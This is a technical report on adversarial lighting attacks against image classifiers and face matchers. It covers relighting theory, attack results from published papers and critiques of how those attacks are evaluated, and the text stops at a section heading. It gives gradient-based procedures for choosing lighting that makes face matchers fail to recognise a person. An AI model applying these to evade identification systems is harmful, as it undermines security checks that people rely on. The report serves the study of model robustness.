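# Adversarial lighting: how relighting and illumination changes mislead vision models

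## How light makes an image, and what an adversarial example is

Adversarial lighting is light chosen to make a computer vision model misread a scene that a person still reads correctly. An attacker may move or dim a lamp, cast a shadow across a sign, or edit a photograph so that its lighting seems to have changed, but the object itself stays the same. A vision model is a program, now almost always a neural network trained on many pictures, that takes in pixel values and returns a label, a caption or a match between two faces. Most of the research dates from 2018 onwards. It began with computer-generated objects and moved on to faces, road signs and models that describe pictures in words.

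Research on adversarial lighting combines older theory from computer graphics about how light forms an image with earlier security research on adversarial examples.

### Adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used an optimiser to compute changes too faint for a person to notice, and found that by adding these to test images they could alter the network's answer almost at will. NIST, the US standards agency, traces the idea back further in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025), to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li and to attacks on spam filters in 2004.

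Definitions of an adversarial example still differ, and the difference matters for lighting. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses a narrow definition, in which the altered input's pixel values must be very close to the original's. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, use a much wider one that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles an earlier input. A change of light usually fails the narrow definition because it changes many pixel values by a large amount, while the wide definition would include images that nobody could interpret. This report uses a definition between the two, in which an adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model errs while a person still interprets it correctly.

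In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's internals and can compute the gradient, which describes how the model's error would change with a small change in each input number. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see the model's answers. The attacker can estimate a gradient by trying different inputs if the answers include confidence scores, but the search is slower if they include only labels. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

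An attacker with no access to the target model can still rely on transfer, where an example made for one model also fools another. Szegedy's group had already noticed that their examples remained difficult for networks with different layers, and even for networks trained on different images. The attacker builds or borrows a substitute model, runs a white-box attack on it, and hopes the result also fools the target.

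Every attack also needs a budget, usually written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change that the rules allow. In an additive noise attack, the budget applies to pixels. Write x for the image and δ for the noise, with one entry per pixel and colour channel. The attacker looks for

x̃ = x + δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every entry i,

such that the model errs on x̃. Each entry can move independently of its neighbours. The fast gradient sign method spends the whole budget in one step, raising a pixel by ε where that increases the model's error and lowering it by ε elsewhere. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and pulls any pixel that has strayed too far back to the limit.

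A lighting attack searches over a description of the light, or over a brightness edit that imitates one. If R is the procedure that draws the scene under given light, and L is a list of numbers describing the original light, the attacker looks for

x̃ = R(scene, L′), with |L′ⱼ − Lⱼ| ≤ ε for every lighting number j.

*Adversarial Relighting Against Face Recognition* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) uses a limit of this form on nine lighting numbers. Relighting is the general name for what R does, which is to produce the image that the same scene would give under different light. The two epsilons have different units, so they aren't directly comparable. A modest limit on the lighting numbers may allow very large changes in pixels.

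Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018) argued in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* for budgets that limit changes in lighting rather than in pixels, because independent pixel changes don't correspond to anything that happens in front of a camera. They also showed images side by side in which the largest pixel change was about 0.82. The picture altered with noise looked broken, while those altered by changing the light or slightly deforming the object looked far more realistic.

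### From light to pixels

A pixel records how much light reaches the camera from one small patch of surface. For a matte surface, this amount is a product of two things:

pixel value = albedo × shading.

Albedo, or reflectance, is the share of light that a surface reflects. It is a property of the object. White paper, for example, has a high albedo and charcoal has a low one. Shading is the amount of light that reaches the surface, which depends on the lamp and the surface's angle to it.

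The standard model of a matte surface is the Lambertian one. For a single distant lamp it reads

I = ρ · s · max(0, n · l),

where I is the pixel value, ρ the albedo, s the strength of the lamp, n the normal (the direction that the surface faces) and l the direction towards the lamp. Both directions have length one, so n · l is the cosine of the angle between them. A patch that faces the lamp squarely receives the full strength. A patch turned by 60 degrees receives half, because the same beam spreads over twice the area. Once the patch turns past 90 degrees, the cosine is negative and the max sets the value to zero. Where the camera stands does not enter the formula, and a Lambertian surface does look equally bright from every side.

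Take a folded piece of card with albedo 0.8 on both sides of the fold, and let the normals of the two facets lie 60 degrees apart. The lamp has strength 1. If it shines along the first normal, the facets have the values

first facet: 0.8 × cos 0° = 0.8; second facet: 0.8 × cos 60° = 0.4.

If the lamp moves to shine along the second normal, the first facet drops to 0.4 and the second rises to 0.8. Both pixels have changed by 0.4, although the card itself is the same. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, that is 102 grey levels, about thirteen times the common limit of 8 for noise attacks. The edge along the fold has also reversed, from bright-to-dark to dark-to-bright. Halfway between the two positions, with the lamp 30 degrees from each normal, both facets have the value 0.69 and the edge disappears.

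A flat sheet that faces the lamp, with albedo 0.8 on the left and 0.4 on the right, gives the same pair of values as the folded card did at the start. Pixels contain only the product of albedo and shading, and many pairs of factors have the same product. Theorems on illumination invariance make this ambiguity exact. Any system that works from one photograph therefore has to rely on what it has learned about typical surfaces and lights, as a person does. An attacker who controls the light can look for cases where what the model has learned is unreliable.

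### Nine numbers for soft light

In most scenes, light arrives from several sources at once, such as the sky, walls and windows, so a complete description of the lighting would need a brightness for every direction. The image under two lamps is the sum of the images under each lamp alone. The shading of a matte patch is therefore the sum of the brightness from all directions, with each direction weighted by max(0, n · l).

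That weighting covers half the sphere and changes slowly with angle, so it averages away fine detail in the light. Ramamoorthi and Hanrahan (2001), in *An Efficient Representation for Irradiance Environment Maps*, worked out how much detail survives. They described the light with spherical harmonics, smooth functions on a sphere that are used much as sine waves are used for sound. The harmonics are grouped by degree. Degree 0 is a single constant, which represents equal light from every direction. Degree 1 has three functions, each brighter on one side than the other, and degree 2 has five, with somewhat finer patterns. A description of the light up to degree 2 is therefore a list of nine coefficients, one for each function (or 27, if red, green and blue have separate lists).

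A matte surface multiplies every harmonic of a given degree by a fixed factor. Relative to degree 0, the factors are 2/3 for degree 1, 1/4 for degree 2, 0 for degree 3, and −1/24 for degree 4, so fine patterns in the light hardly affect the image. Ramamoorthi and Hanrahan found that nine coefficients reproduce the shading with an average error of about 1%. Basri and Jacobs, who published their full account in 2003, arrived at the same number through work on object recognition. *Nine Points of Light* reports their finding that the images of a convex matte object under all possible lighting lie close to a nine-dimensional linear space. One can therefore mix nearly all of these images from nine basis images.

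Nine coefficients are most accurate when the light is soft. For one distant lamp, the hardest case, the nine-term version of max(0, c), where c is the cosine, is 3/32 + c/2 + 15c²/32. On the folded card, this gives the facet that faces the lamp a value of 0.85 instead of 0.8, and the other facet 0.37 instead of 0.4. A third facet turned 120 degrees away, which should be black, gets a value slightly below zero. Errors of this size matter little in a computer game, but they deserve more attention when an optimiser is searching for unusual lights, because the worst-case error can be much larger than the average.

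Real lamps only add light, but a list of nine coefficients can describe light that is negative from some directions. *Nine Points of Light* describes the images that an object can really produce as a cone, formed by mixing single-lamp images in amounts of zero or more. The nine-dimensional space around the cone also contains mixtures that no lamp could produce. Liu and colleagues treat the harmonics as an implicit safeguard against unrealistic light. The harmonics do exclude sharp, speckled patterns, but they don't by themselves exclude negative light, and neither does a limit of ε on each coefficient, so a careful attack needs a separate check for it.

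The derivation also assumes matte surfaces, distant light, no shadows cast by one part of the scene onto another, and no light bouncing between surfaces. It covers attached shadows, such as the dark side of a ball, because those depend only on which way the surface faces. It leaves out cast shadows, such as that of a nose on a cheek; highlights on metal, wet skin or glossy paint, which move when the camera moves; and light reflected between surfaces, such as the red tint that a brick wall gives a white car beside it. *Nine Points of Light* notes that, even with cast shadows, the images of an object stay near a space of fairly low dimension, though slightly higher than without them.

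The range of shadings that nine coefficients can produce depends on the object's shape. A face has normals in many directions, so its shading can vary widely. A flat road sign has only one normal, so every point on it receives the same shading under the nine-coefficient model. An attacker could therefore only brighten or darken the whole sign or, with separate coefficients for each colour, tint it evenly. A shadow with an edge across the sign, or a torch beam on one corner, needs a different description of light.

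### Possible, natural and unchanged in content

Papers on lighting attacks often call their images realistic, which can refer to three separate requirements: the light must be physically possible, the image must look natural to a viewer, and the content must be preserved, so that a picture of a stop sign is still plainly a picture of a stop sign.

Most of the terms for these distinctions come from Gilmer and colleagues, who sort attacks by what the attacker may do. An indistinguishable change has to escape notice even next to the original. A content-preserving change may be obvious as long as the content remains. In their example, a pirate streams a boxing match and crops or re-films it to get past an automatic copyright filter, and the viewers see the damage but do not mind. A non-suspicious input only has to pass as a real input, and nobody compares it with anything. They treat physical-world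 limits as a largely independent matter. Lighting attacks are almost never indistinguishable, but they can aim to be content-preserving, non-suspicious or both, and a paper should state which.

Lighting can meet one of these demands and fail another. A lamp held under a face in a dark room is physically possible but looks strange. An edited street photograph in which two lamp-posts cast shadows in directions that no single sun could produce may look ordinary at a glance, although the light is impossible. A very dim room is both possible and natural, but if the print on a label becomes unreadable, the content is lost and the model's failure proves nothing. Gilmer and colleagues list adversarial lighting among the things that deceive human eyes. If a person fails under the same light as the model, the image is not an adversarial example in the sense used here.

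Each requirement needs its own evidence. For physical possibility, the best evidence is a new photograph taken under a real lamp, and the next best is an image from a renderer that uses only non-negative light and includes cast shadows. The evidence for content comes from asking people what the picture shows, without telling them the answer. Naturalness has been measured the most, and the common scores differ a good deal in what they measure.

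BRISQUE and NIQE each score a single image without comparing it to an original, and lower scores are better. Both subtract the average brightness of each pixel's neighbourhood from that pixel, then divide the result by the local contrast plus a small constant. In clean photographs, the results follow a regular, roughly bell-shaped distribution, but noise, blur and heavy compression disturb it. BRISQUE passes a summary of the distribution to a formula fitted to people's ratings of damaged pictures. NIQE measures how far the summary lies from that of a collection of undamaged photographs, and uses no ratings.

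Both scores are weak tests of lighting because of their opening calculation. If the light on a patch doubles, the pixel value, the neighbourhood average and the contrast all double, so the quotient barely changes. Smooth relighting therefore leaves BRISQUE and NIQE almost unchanged, even if the light comes from an impossible direction, unless it drives parts of the image to pure black or white. Pixel noise disturbs what the scores measure, so when a lighting attack beats a noise attack on NIQE, much of the advantage comes from how the score is calculated.

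LPIPS compares two images by running both through a trained neural network and adding up the differences between the network's internal responses, with weights fitted to human judgments of similarity. A low value means the images look alike. LPIPS measures change more than naturalness, so two natural images of the same street, one at noon and one at dusk, may have a high value.

Some more recent papers use a vision-language model (VLM), a model that links images and text, to rate on a fixed scale how natural the image looks. A VLM can in principle account for shadow directions and odd reflections, which the statistical scores ignore. But its rating depends on how the prompt is worded, and a VLM from the same family as the model under attack may share the weakness that the attack exploits. Human ratings remain the reference for all of these measures, provided that raters answer separately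 whether the image looks natural and what it shows.

### The random-lighting control

A random-lighting control shows how much an attack's search for harmful lighting contributes to its success. The control applies the same kind of lighting change as the attack, but with parameters drawn at random. Suppose a paper reports a lighting attack that makes a classifier fail on 60% of images. Dark or uneven light may harm the classifier in general, so random lighting might do nearly as well. If random lighting causes failure on 50% of the images, the search has added ten percentage points, and the remaining failures reflect the classifier's general fragility.

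Noise attacks need such a control less than lighting attacks do, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that, for small changes, the model's error responds in proportion to each of n input numbers, and about equally strongly to each. If an attacker moves every number by ε in the harmful direction, all n contributions add up. If the directions are random, most contributions cancel, and the total is typically only about √n times the size of one contribution. Searching for the harmful directions therefore beats chance by a factor of about √n. That factor is about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 numbers, but only 3 for nine lighting coefficients, so random lighting changes can come much closer to matching a search. The assumption of proportional response is crude for changes as large as those in lighting, but the two factors differ so much that the conclusion doesn't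 depend on it.

The comparison is fair only if the random lights come from the same range as the searched ones and the same tool renders both. Using the same tool matters most for relighting models that repaint the whole photograph, because the repainting may blur lettering or alter a texture, and the classifier may fail for that reason instead of the new light. The random images are repainted too, so these errors should also appear in them. Relighting each photograph with its own original light isolates the tool's effect.

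The attack and the random baseline must also get the same number of attempts. If one random light makes the model fail 5% of the time and the draws are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 random lights makes it fail is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, which is more than 99%. Some images are more robust than others, so the average over a test set is lower, but the effect is still large. An attack that tries 100 lights per image and keeps the worst should therefore be compared with the worst of 100 random lights. Papers that compare it with the average single random light overstate the benefit of the search, because some of the gain comes from trying more lights.

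Zhang and colleagues show a random relighting alongside their optimised ones, which makes theirs one of the more careful designs. In their example, the optimised light lowers the face-matching score much further than the random light does. However, the two conditions are only loosely matched. The optimiser takes ten gradient-guided steps, while the random light is drawn only once. They also describe the random light as a uniform draw between −ε and ε, whereas the optimised light must stay within ε of the original light. If the draw is the light itself rather than an offset from the original, the two conditions cover different sets of lights, which may account for part of the gap in scores.

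## Rendered objects under optimised lighting

Early lighting attacks used objects that existed only as computer models. A renderer, the program that draws an image of a three-dimensional scene, lets an attacker control the light exactly and redraw the same object hundreds of times with nothing else changed. In *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017) fed a renderer's images to an image classifier. The combined system turned scene properties such as the light into a label, so the team could search for a small change in the scene that altered the label.

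They used two renderers. One was a neural network trained on examples to imitate rendering. Because gradients pass easily through a neural network, a white-box search could cover the surface's normals, the brightness of the light from each direction, and the material. The other was Blender, a free graphics program that produces better images but supplies no gradients. The team estimated Blender's gradients by moving one number at a time slightly up and down and comparing the outputs. Five numbers described the light in Blender: the strength of the surrounding light, the strength of one lamp, and the lamp's three position coordinates.

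The main test used ShapeNet, a collection of 3D models in 55 categories, and two classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-34, which the team had tuned on ShapeNet images. They attacked 233 images that both classifiers labelled correctly. With the learned renderer, the attacks succeeded at these rates:

| What the attacker could change | AlexNet | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100.00% | 99.57% |
| Surface normals | 89.27% | 88.41% |
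| Light | 29.61% | 14.16% |
| Material | 18.88% | 3.43% |
| Normals, light and material together | 94.42% | 94.85% |

Changing the light alone fooled the models far less often than pixel noise did. Zeng and colleagues explain that changing one surface normal affects only a small patch of the image, while changing the light alters many pixels together. They also kept the light close to its starting point so that a viewer would not notice the change, and allowed no pixel to change by more than 18 grey levels. On the folded card from the earlier example, the lamp can move only about 6 degrees before one facet changes by that much. Few pixels reached the limit (fewer than two per image on average for light attacks on ResNet-34), but only because the team took small steps to stay clear of it and stopped after 120 steps. The 14% and 30% success rates therefore apply only to faint changes of light,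 and larger changes, such as moving a lamp across the room, could be much more effective.

The Blender attacks had even less success. They could change the lighting and the object's colour, position and rotation together, but they fooled AlexNet on 14 of 102 images and ResNet-34 on 6. Pixel attacks with the same number of steps fooled them on 99 and 102. Changing the light had more effect on a model that answers questions about simple scenes of coloured blocks. With the learned renderer, it made 48.67% of the model's previously correct answers wrong, compared with 96.33% for changing pixels.

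Zeng's team also started with images that AlexNet misclassified because of added pixel noise, and searched for surface normals, lighting and material that would render the same image. The search barely reduced the difference between the rendered and noisy images, and AlexNet kept the wrong label in only 8 cases. At least in their renderer, most pixel-noise images don't correspond to any change in the scene other than repainting the object point by point.

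### From classifier error to a change of light

In a 2019 paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Liu and colleagues replaced the learned renderer with formulas for how light forms an image, and worked out the derivatives by hand. They argued that a network that learns rendering from examples favours the style of those examples, and that the quality of its gradients depends on how well it was trained. They also reported that Zeng's method took 12 minutes on average to find a new adversarial example, while theirs took a few seconds.

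Their object is a mesh, a surface made of small flat triangles, each with one normal and one albedo. They describe the light with 49 spherical-harmonic coefficients for each of red, green and blue, or 147 numbers in all. Forty-nine coefficients cover degrees 0 to 6, well beyond the nine that matter most for a matte surface. The search starts from a real lighting environment that Ramamoorthi and Hanrahan had published. For one colour, the value of a pixel is

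I = ρ · Σⱼ Uⱼ aⱼ Yⱼ(n),

where ρ is the albedo of the triangle that the pixel shows, n is its normal, Uⱼ is a lighting coefficient, Yⱼ(n) is the value of the matching harmonic in the direction n, and aⱼ is the fixed factor by which a matte surface multiplies harmonics of that degree.

Although the lighting has 147 coefficients, the attack effectively uses little more than nine per colour. The factor aⱼ is zero for degrees 3 and 5, so the search never changes 18 of each colour's 49 coefficients. At degree 6, the factor is only 1/64 of its value at degree 0.

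The attacker next needs a cost C that falls as the classifier gets worse. In the paper's scheme this is

C = log p(correct label) − log p(chosen wrong label),

where p is the probability that the classifier assigns. The second term is optional, and without it the attack accepts any wrong label. The chain rule then connects the cost to each lighting coefficient:

∂C/∂Uⱼ = Σ over pixels of (∂C/∂I) · (∂I/∂Uⱼ).

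The first factor measures how the cost responds to one pixel. It comes from the classifier, exactly as in a noise attack. The second measures how that pixel responds to the light. From the formula for I, it is simply ρ aⱼ Yⱼ(n), which stays the same however the light changes. The attacker updates all the coefficients at once,

U ← U − γ · ∂C/∂U,

where γ sets the size of the step, then redraws the image and repeats. Liu and colleagues say that an attack normally takes fewer than ten rounds.

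The folded card shows one such step in numbers. Place a lamp of strength s₁ along the first facet's normal and another of strength s₂ along the second's, starting with s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 0. The facets then have the values

I₁ = 0.8 (s₁ + 0.5 s₂) and I₂ = 0.8 (0.5 s₁ + s₂),

or 0.8 and 0.4. Suppose that the cost falls by one unit for each unit that the first facet darkens, and by one unit for each unit that the second brightens. The derivative for s₁ is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and for s₂ it is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. With γ = 0.5, the first lamp drops to 0.8 and the second rises to 0.2, and the facets move to 0.72 and 0.48. The classifier's gradient asked for opposite changes on the two facets, and the lamps could deliver them because the facets have different normals.

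Two pixels on the same facet have the same normal, so any change of light brightens or darkens both. If the classifier's gradient is positive at one pixel and negative at the other, the two contributions cancel when summed. This removes much of the gradient that a noise attack would exploit and leaves only the part that follows the object's shape and albedo.

Like the nine-coefficient model, the formulas assume matte surfaces, distant light, and no cast shadows or bounced light. A sleeve therefore casts no shadow on the front of a shirt, even when the optimised light comes from the left.

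### What the lighting attacks achieved

The main target was ResNet-101, a network trained on ImageNet photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the network correctly labels a T-shirt with 86% confidence. Under the optimised light, its top label becomes "miniskirt" at 28%, with "T-shirt" second at 21%. It labels a second image "water tower" at 48%, ahead of "street sign", probably the correct label, at 18%.

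The new light on the T-shirt mostly reduced the classifier's confidence in the right label without producing high confidence in a wrong one. Shape attacks with the same renderer produced much more confident errors. After small shifts in the objects' surfaces, the classifier labelled a banana as a slug with 91% confidence and a loggerhead turtle as an assault rifle with 87%.

An attacker can also optimise one light for several cameras by summing their losses. Liu and colleagues' conference poster shows a pair of boots that the classifier recognises from three angles with at least 98% confidence. Under a single altered light, it labels the three views "bottle" at 15%, "cannon" at 20% and "sleeping bag" at 98%.

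To measure transfer, they gave 5,000 images that fooled a ResNet to four other networks:

| Network | Year | Fooled by lighting | Fooled by shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 81.2% | 70.3% |
| VGG | 2014 | 65.0% | 58.9% |
| SqueezeNet | 2016 | 78.6% | 71.1% |
| DenseNet | 2017 | 43.5% | 40.1% |

These rates are high, but they lack a baseline. The team chose scenes that ResNet-101 labelled correctly under the original light, but it reports no such check for the other four networks. AlexNet is a much weaker classifier than ResNet-101 and may have mislabelled many of the same objects under the original light. Each such image would count as a successful transfer. The results are consistent with this, since the two least accurate networks, AlexNet and SqueezeNet, have the highest rates. DenseNet's 43.5% is probably the closest to a true transfer rate, although it may also include some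 errors that DenseNet would have made anyway.

Liu and colleagues also tested how well an attack works from new viewpoints. For a given shape, they sampled 500 views that the model classified correctly, optimised the light or the shape for a few of them, and tested the result on the rest. A light optimised for one view fooled the classifier on 29.4% of unseen views, and a light optimised for five views fooled it on 64.2%. Shape changes fooled it on only 0.6% and 3.6%, respectively.

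A plausible explanation for the gap is that a matte surface looks equally bright from every side, so the altered shading stays on the object as the camera moves round it. A light that hides the folds of a shirt from the front still hides most of them from a little to the left. Shape changes are tiny shifts of surface points, chosen to alter the shading in one image, and moving points hidden in that image wouldn't help the attack. The gap is the paper's most useful result for an attacker who can't control where the camera will be, such as one who targets a passing car.

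The test of unseen views also needs a control for brightness, because a light that simply leaves the object too dark would carry over to other views just as well. The optimiser can move towards such lighting. In a separate experiment that used adversarially lit images as training data, Liu and colleagues capped the search at 30 steps to avoid extremes "such as turning the lights off". They don't report how bright the objects were in the test of unseen views.

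They did compare optimised with random lighting in another experiment, on 10,000 attacks against the classifier. Neither kind of light could change any coefficient by more than 0.1 from its starting value. Within the same limit, the optimised lights fooled the classifier more often, so the search did help. But the search took several guided steps per image, and the paper doesn't mention giving the random lights more than one try each, so part of the advantage may come from the extra attempts.

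A limit of 0.1 on each coefficient also permits large changes in brightness. The rendering formula adds up the contributions of all the coefficients, so an attacker who moves each by 0.1 in the right direction can change the brightness of a patch with albedo 0.8 by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 50 grey levels, nearly three times the most that Zeng's team allowed. Much of the improvement on Zeng's success rates may come from allowing these larger changes.

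### Daylight as a restriction

Because the free search gives each colour its own coefficients, it may produce lighting that would need stage lights, such as greenish light from the left and reddish light from below. Liu and colleagues therefore tried a version that allows only daylight. They used the Preetham skylight model, a formula fitted to atmospheric data. It calculates the brightness of a clear or hazy sky from the sun's position, given as two angles, and turbidity, a measure of how cloudy the air is.

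The attack adds only one step to the gradient calculation. A change in the sun's height alters the lighting coefficients, then the pixels, then the classifier's output, so the derivative of the output with respect to the sun's height is the product of the derivatives of each step. The paper reports an example in which a change of skylight fooled the classifier, but notes that such examples were harder to find because the skylight model has so few parameters. It gives no success rate.

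This is because the free search can move directly towards the most harmful light nearby in a 147-dimensional space, while the possible skies form only a three-dimensional surface within that space. At any point on the surface, the optimiser can follow only the part of the gradient that lies along it, and the most harmful direction usually points off the surface. For instance, the most harmful change might be to add pink light from the ground, which no position of the sun can produce. The surface also has edges, since the sun can't go below the horizon or higher than straight overhead.

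The skylight test is more useful than the unconstrained one, though, for predicting whether a camera will fail outdoors, because real daylight could roughly reproduce any failure it finds. It also has only three parameters, few enough to test combinations across their full range. Steps of 5 degrees in the sun's height and direction, with ten levels of turbidity, make about 13,000 images per object and viewpoint, which a renderer and a classifier can process quickly. This sweep would measure the share of skies under which the classifier fails and show whether the search had missed any failures, without needing gradients or access to the model's internals.

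### How realistic were the scenes?

Liu and colleagues' side-by-side pictures are persuasive evidence that relit images look more realistic than noisy ones, but weaker evidence that the attacks would work on real objects.

The objects were 75 textured models from online marketplaces. The team varied the field of view, the background and the camera angle, and kept only arrangements that ResNet-101 labelled correctly. Some selection is unavoidable, because attacking an image that the classifier already misreads shows nothing. But the team doesn't say how many arrangements it discarded. If ResNet-101 recognised a model in only a few arrangements, it may have barely recognised it in those, and a small change of light could cause an error. The team does chart the classifier's confidence on 10,000 of the selected images and reports that it was high, which is some reassurance. However, 10,000 images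 of 75 models is more than 130 images per model, so the results cover far fewer kinds of object than the number of images suggests.

That chart is also the paper's main check on the renderer. It shows that a network trained on photographs can recognise the rendered objects before an attack, but it covers only the original lighting. The paper reports no study of whether the objects still look natural to people after the attack. A T-shirt under the optimised light may look odd to a person too, or be hard to identify, in which case the classifier's 28% for "miniskirt" would be a less serious failure.

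Another difficulty is that some scenes place the object in front of a real photograph, which the rendering formula does not cover. When the attack changes the light, the object gets darker on one side while the street or lawn behind it stays the same, so the image shows a combination of lights that no camera would record. Liu and colleagues found that backgrounds had little influence on the predictions, so this mismatch probably did not cause many of the failures.

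The five classifiers are also old, dating from 2012 to 2017. All are convolutional networks, which build up a label from small local filters. The paper is good evidence that some lighting could mislead these networks and that a gradient search could find it in seconds, but its percentages are not estimates for today's models.

### Rendering attacks after 2018

Later researchers adopted the method more than its focus on lighting. In *MeshAdv: Adversarial Meshes for Visual Recognition*, Xiao and colleagues (2019) changed an object's shape and texture while keeping the light and camera fixed. They fooled the classifiers DenseNet and Inception-v3, as well as YOLOv3, a detector that finds and labels objects in a scene. They also showed people the altered objects and concluded that the changes were negligible to a human viewer.

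*RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys 28 papers on attacks that use differentiable renderers, which supply gradients. Fifteen of the papers attack texture, seven geometry and five an object's pose. Only two, by Zeng's and Liu's teams, attack illumination. Hull and colleagues call illumination attacks underexplored and blame a lack of tools that can control light realistically across a whole scene.

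Newer rendering methods, such as neural radiance fields and Gaussian splatting, can build a detailed 3D model of a real place from ordinary photographs, which would answer the complaint about synthetic objects. In their usual form, however, they store the colours the cameras saw, with the original light mixed in. To relight the scene, an attacker would first have to separate albedo from shading, and photographs taken under one light don't provide enough information to determine that separation.

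The survey includes evidence that other physical changes are just as damaging. Alcorn and colleagues (2019) rotated objects that Inception-v3 recognised in their usual position, and the network misclassified them in 97% of possible poses. At that rate, random poses can fool the network without an optimised attack, and the same may be true of unusual light for some objects. Another surveyed paper, *ViewFool* (2022), searched for harmful camera positions and found that ViT-B/16, a transformer, withstood them better than the convolutional ResNet-50. Transformers came into wide use for images only after Liu's paper, so this result is another reason not to apply the paper's success rates to newer models, although robustness to a new viewpoint doesn't guarantee robustness to a new light.

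## Face recognition under a chosen light direction

An attacker relighting a photograph of a face doesn't know the face's shape or albedo, both of which are known exactly for a rendered object. Zhang and colleagues found a way to relight a face without knowing its albedo, so they only had to estimate its shape and original light. They published a journal version in 2024.

Their targets were face matchers, models that check whether two photographs show the same person. According to *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026), almost every modern matcher turns a cropped and aligned face, usually 112 by 112 pixels, into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. It compares two embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and lower as they diverge. A phone that checks its owner's face accepts any similarity above a set threshold,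 while a police search returns the most similar faces in a collection. In both cases, an attacker can hide a person by pushing the embedding of a new photograph away from the embeddings of that person's earlier photographs.

### Relighting by a ratio of shadings

For a matte surface, the original photograph has the pixel value

I = ρ · f(n, L),

where L is the list of nine lighting coefficients, f is the shading that they produce, and ρ and n are the albedo and the normal, as before. Under a new light L′, the same patch of skin would have the value I′ = ρ · f(n, L′). Dividing the second equation by the first removes the albedo:

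I′ = I · f(n, L′) / f(n, L).

The attacker multiplies each pixel by its new shading and divides it by its old shading. The idea goes back to the "quotient image" of Shashua and Riklin-Raviv (2001).

If a pixel on the cheek has the value 0.6 and the shading there falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the quotient is one half and the new value is 0.3. Calculating the albedo first gives the same result (0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, and 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3), but the attacker doesn't need to do this. A mole on the same cheek with half the albedo goes from 0.3 to 0.15, so it is still half as bright as the skin around it. Moles, eyebrows and the edges of the lips therefore keep their local contrast, and the attack can alter only the broad pattern of light and dark across the face.

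The nine-coefficient model leaves out cast shadows, so the method treats the nose's shadow on a cheek as dark skin. The shadow then stays in place when the attacker moves the light to the other side. Relighting can also amplify camera noise in dark regions. Raising a patch's shading from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies its pixel values, including the noise, by five.

The attacker searches within the budget ε for the light L′ that minimises the cosine similarity between the relit face and the original photograph. Each of the ten steps moves every coefficient up or down by ε/10, depending on the sign of the gradient. The attacker needs no second photograph of the person and doesn't try to make the face resemble anyone else's.

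Before the search's first step, the relit face is identical to the original, so their similarity is 1, the highest possible value. The gradient there is zero and gives no direction for the first move. The program has to either add a small random change to the light direction or follow its own rounding errors, and the paper doesn't state which was used. Repeating the search with different random changes might find lights that reduce the similarity further, so the published scores may understate how effective the method is.

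The team also trained a faster version that relights a face in a single pass, without a search. One network estimates the light in the photograph, a second turns that estimate into an adversarial light, and a third redraws the face under it. They trained the second network to lower the matcher's similarity score while keeping the average pixel change small. In one variant, this network also adjusts to the individual face.

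### How far the scores fell

For each person in the test, the team took sixteen photographs, relit eight of them and compared these with the other eight and with the photographs of everyone else. They summarised the results as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random pair of photographs of one person scores higher than a random pair showing two different people. A perfect matcher has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. If two same-person pairs score 0.8 and 0.6, and two different-person pairs score 0.7 and 0.2, the same-person pair scores higher in three of the four comparisons, so the AUC is 0.75.

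The table shows the results on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The search used only FaceNet, so the figures for ArcFace and CosFace measure transfer.

| Budget ε | FaceNet, random light | FaceNet, searched light | ArcFace, searched light | CosFace, searched light | BRISQUE, searched light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 0.9965 | 0.9965 | 0.9459 | 0.9613 | 33.48 |
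| 0.1 | 0.9962 | 0.9946 | 0.9374 | 0.9527 | 33.24 |
| 0.2 | 0.9953 | 0.9841 | 0.9168 | 0.9317 | 34.38 |
| 0.4 | 0.9928 | 0.8952 | 0.8394 | 0.8486 | 39.87 |
| 0.8 | 0.9506 | 0.7245 | 0.7300 | 0.7328 | 44.68 |

On the original photographs, FaceNet ranks a pair of strangers above a same-person pair in about 0.35% of comparisons. The largest lighting change found by search raises this to 27.6%, and the largest random change raises it to 4.9%. With the one-step network, the AUC is 0.963, between the AUCs for searches at budgets of 0.2 and 0.4. The pattern is the same on a second collection, VGGFace2, where the AUC falls from 0.9736 to 0.6789 at the largest budget.

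For the random baseline in the experiments, Zhang and colleagues randomly changed the original light, so the random and searched lights cover the same range, which their description of the earlier example left in doubt. However, they applied the random lights with DPR, a neural network that relights portraits, and the searched lights with the quotient formula. Amplified camera noise and leftover shadows would then make recognition harder for FaceNet only in the searched images.

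Transfer is surprisingly strong at small budgets, since an attack normally does most damage to the model it was built on. At 0.2, light optimised against FaceNet lowers FaceNet's own AUC by 0.012, but lowers those of ArcFace and CosFace by about 0.03. ArcFace and CosFace also do worse than FaceNet on the original photographs, although ArcFace is newer and usually more accurate. The team's way of cropping faces may have suited FaceNet better and left the other two with less margin for any disturbance. The results for random light are consistent with this, since at the largest budget it accounts for about a third of the loss for ArcFace and CosFace, but only a sixth for FaceNet. The optimised lights do transfer, but some of the damage probably occurs because ArcFace and CosFace are more fragile in general.

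AUC is also a limited measure of security. A door lock might use a threshold that admits one stranger in 10,000, and the relevant measure is then how many rightful users it rejects at that threshold. AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that would be impractical for a lock, so two attacks with the same AUC could lock out very different numbers of people.

### The cost in image quality

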